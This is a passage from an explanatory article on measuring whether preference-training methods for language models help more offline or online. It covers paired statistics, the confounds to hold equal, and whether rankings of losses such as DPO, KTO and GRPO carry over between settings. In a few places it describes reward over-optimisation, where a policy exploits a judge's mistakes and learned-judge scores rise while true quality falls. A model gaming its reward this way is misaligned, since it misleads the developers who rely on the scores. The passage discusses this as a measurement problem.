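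Averaging several answers per prompt can reduce that number. Wang found that chance variation in models' answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, combining pairing with averaging reduced the typical error in a measured difference from 6 points to between 1 and 2.

The four runs then need repeating with other models, labellers and tasks. In the experiments with Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2, for example, the starting model determined whether fixed or self-generated data helped more. Continuing the invented example:

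| Condition | G_off | G_on | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, labeller 1, dialogue | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Model A, labeller 2, dialogue | 7 | 1 | −6 |
| Model B, labeller 1, dialogue | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Model B, labeller 1, summaries | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.6 to 8.4 | 0.4 to 5.6 | −8.0 to 4.0 |

The method now appears to help in both settings on average, but the data still don't show whether it helps equally in each. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the four conditions as independent even though they share models and labellers. The average can also hide a failure, as PUGC's would if it included the Skywork judge, so the result for the worst condition is worth reporting too.

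To claim that the gains are equal, an experimenter must first decide what difference is too small to matter, say 2 points, and then show that the whole interval for D lies between −2 and 2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such equivalence tests. It also checks for false alarms by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

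Liu and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct provide all four results for each of three losses. They tested their humanline changes (a moving reference model and clipped probability ratios) both on stored data and online. The table gives the gains in length-adjusted win rate.

| Loss | Offline gain | Online gain | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.8 | 1.9 | −4.9 |
| KTO | 4.8 | 0.3 | −4.5 |
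| GRPO | 9.7 | 1.1 | −8.7 |

By the same rule of thumb, D has a standard error of about 1.9, so humanline probably helps less online than offline with all three losses. Each online gain is too small to distinguish from zero on its own. The smaller online gains fit Liu and colleagues' theory, and the ordinary online runs already updated their reference model regularly.

### What to hold equal

The measure is only as good as the comparison behind it. Seven things should be equal, or at least reported:

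- The human labels behind the reward model. If the online judge has learned from comparisons that the offline policy never saw, extra information can look like a benefit of fresh responses. In the work on online AI feedback, a larger judge turned a loss against offline DPO into a clear win. *SimPO* (2024) also reports significantly better results after a stronger reward model ranked the training data.
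- The prompts. Better or more relevant questions can pass for a better method. Without its reference texts, PUGC still scored 31.12%, so about half of its lead over the UltraFeedback baseline came from something else, probably the new questions.
- The number of training steps. Extra updates move the policy further, which can raise its score or push it into over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues discarded online pairs with nearly equal scores and used 22% more prompts to make up for them. This kept the number of training pairs about equal but gave the online policy more varied prompts.
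- Computing time. Without this control, a more expensive procedure can look like a better one. Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments, time that an offline developer could spend on more data or a larger model. Equal steps and equal time are incompatible here, so both comparisons are worth reporting.
- Tuning effort. A neglected baseline flatters any new method. Three adjustments to PPO were enough to reverse its result against iterative DPO on code, and *SimPO* found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over the standard version.
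- Response length. With a judge that favours long answers, mere wordiness can pass for improvement. Raw and length-adjusted results together make this visible.
- The separation of labeller and evaluator. If one model does both jobs, a policy that has learned to exploit its mistakes gets credit for them. Two models from the same family may share some of those mistakes.

### Does the ranking of losses carry over?

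A developer may want to choose a loss using offline experiments, which take less compute, and then train with it online. This works only if the losses rank similarly offline and online, and few studies test several losses in both settings.

Liu and colleagues did so with the same reward model and the same pool of prompts.

| Loss | Offline, length-adjusted | Online, length-adjusted | Offline, raw | Online, raw |
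|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 23.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.5% | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.1% | 12.6% | 18.8% |

On the length-adjusted measure, GRPO goes from last place offline to level with DPO online. On the raw measure, the order is the same in both settings. Online GRPO wrote shorter answers than online DPO, so whether the ranking carries over depends on whether one adjusts for length. GRPO's last place offline is fairly secure, since it was also last, by a wider margin, when Gemma 2 9B had written the stored responses. The online result may understate how well GRPO can do, because Liu and colleagues limited it to two responses per prompt, so it could not use finer differences in score.

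*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared two losses that fit the policy's implied rewards, β log(π/π_ref), to a reward model's scores. The squared loss takes the gap between the two rewards for each response, subtracts the average gap for the other responses to the same prompt, and squares the result. The KL loss turns both sets of rewards into probabilities and minimises the KL divergence between them. A reward model with 340 billion parameters served as the true judge, scoring the offline data and evaluating every model. Online, the policy learned either from this judge or from a reward model trained on the offline preference pairs. Training used four responses per prompt. The table gives win rates against the starting model on 1,024 prompts from real conversations.

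| Model and loss | Offline | Online, true judge | Online, learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, KL loss | 70.2% | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, squared loss | 60.1% | 77.9% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, KL loss | 77.1% | 85.7% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, squared loss | 76.1% | 78.5% | 52.6% |

With the true judge, the KL loss came first in both settings and at both model sizes. Its lead shrank from 10.1 points offline to 0.7 online on the 8B model, but grew from 1.0 to 7.2 on the 70B model. With the squared loss as the baseline, D is −9.4 for the smaller model and +6.2 for the larger, so a study of either model alone would have been misleading. On a second set of prompts, D had the same signs but was smaller in magnitude, at −5.4 and +1.8. The 70B figures come from single runs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also report that online training with the squared loss broke down partway through in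 one comparison, so instability may explain part of the larger gap.

The learned judge was so poor that the choice of loss hardly mattered, and both losses did much worse with it than offline training did. This conflicts with the earlier experiments, in which online training beat offline training with a judge trained on the offline pairs. Here the learned judge's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell, a clear case of over-optimisation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did not try to find the best way to train that judge, so a better one might have restored the online advantage.

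The true judge provided both the labels and the evaluations. This setup suits the question of which loss best optimises a given judge, but it can't show which loss is less likely to exploit that judge's mistakes.

The human ratings from the work on online AI feedback give a third ranking. On summaries, DPO came first, SLiC second and IPO third in both settings, but the gap between DPO and IPO shrank from 0.53 points offline to 0.11 online on a five-point scale.

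In all three studies, the loss that did best offline also did best online, or matched the best. The ranking of the other losses and the size of the lead carried over less reliably. Offline experiments therefore seem useful for finding a good candidate, but not for ruling out the others. On length-adjusted scores, offline experiments would have ruled out GRPO, which did as well as DPO when trained online.
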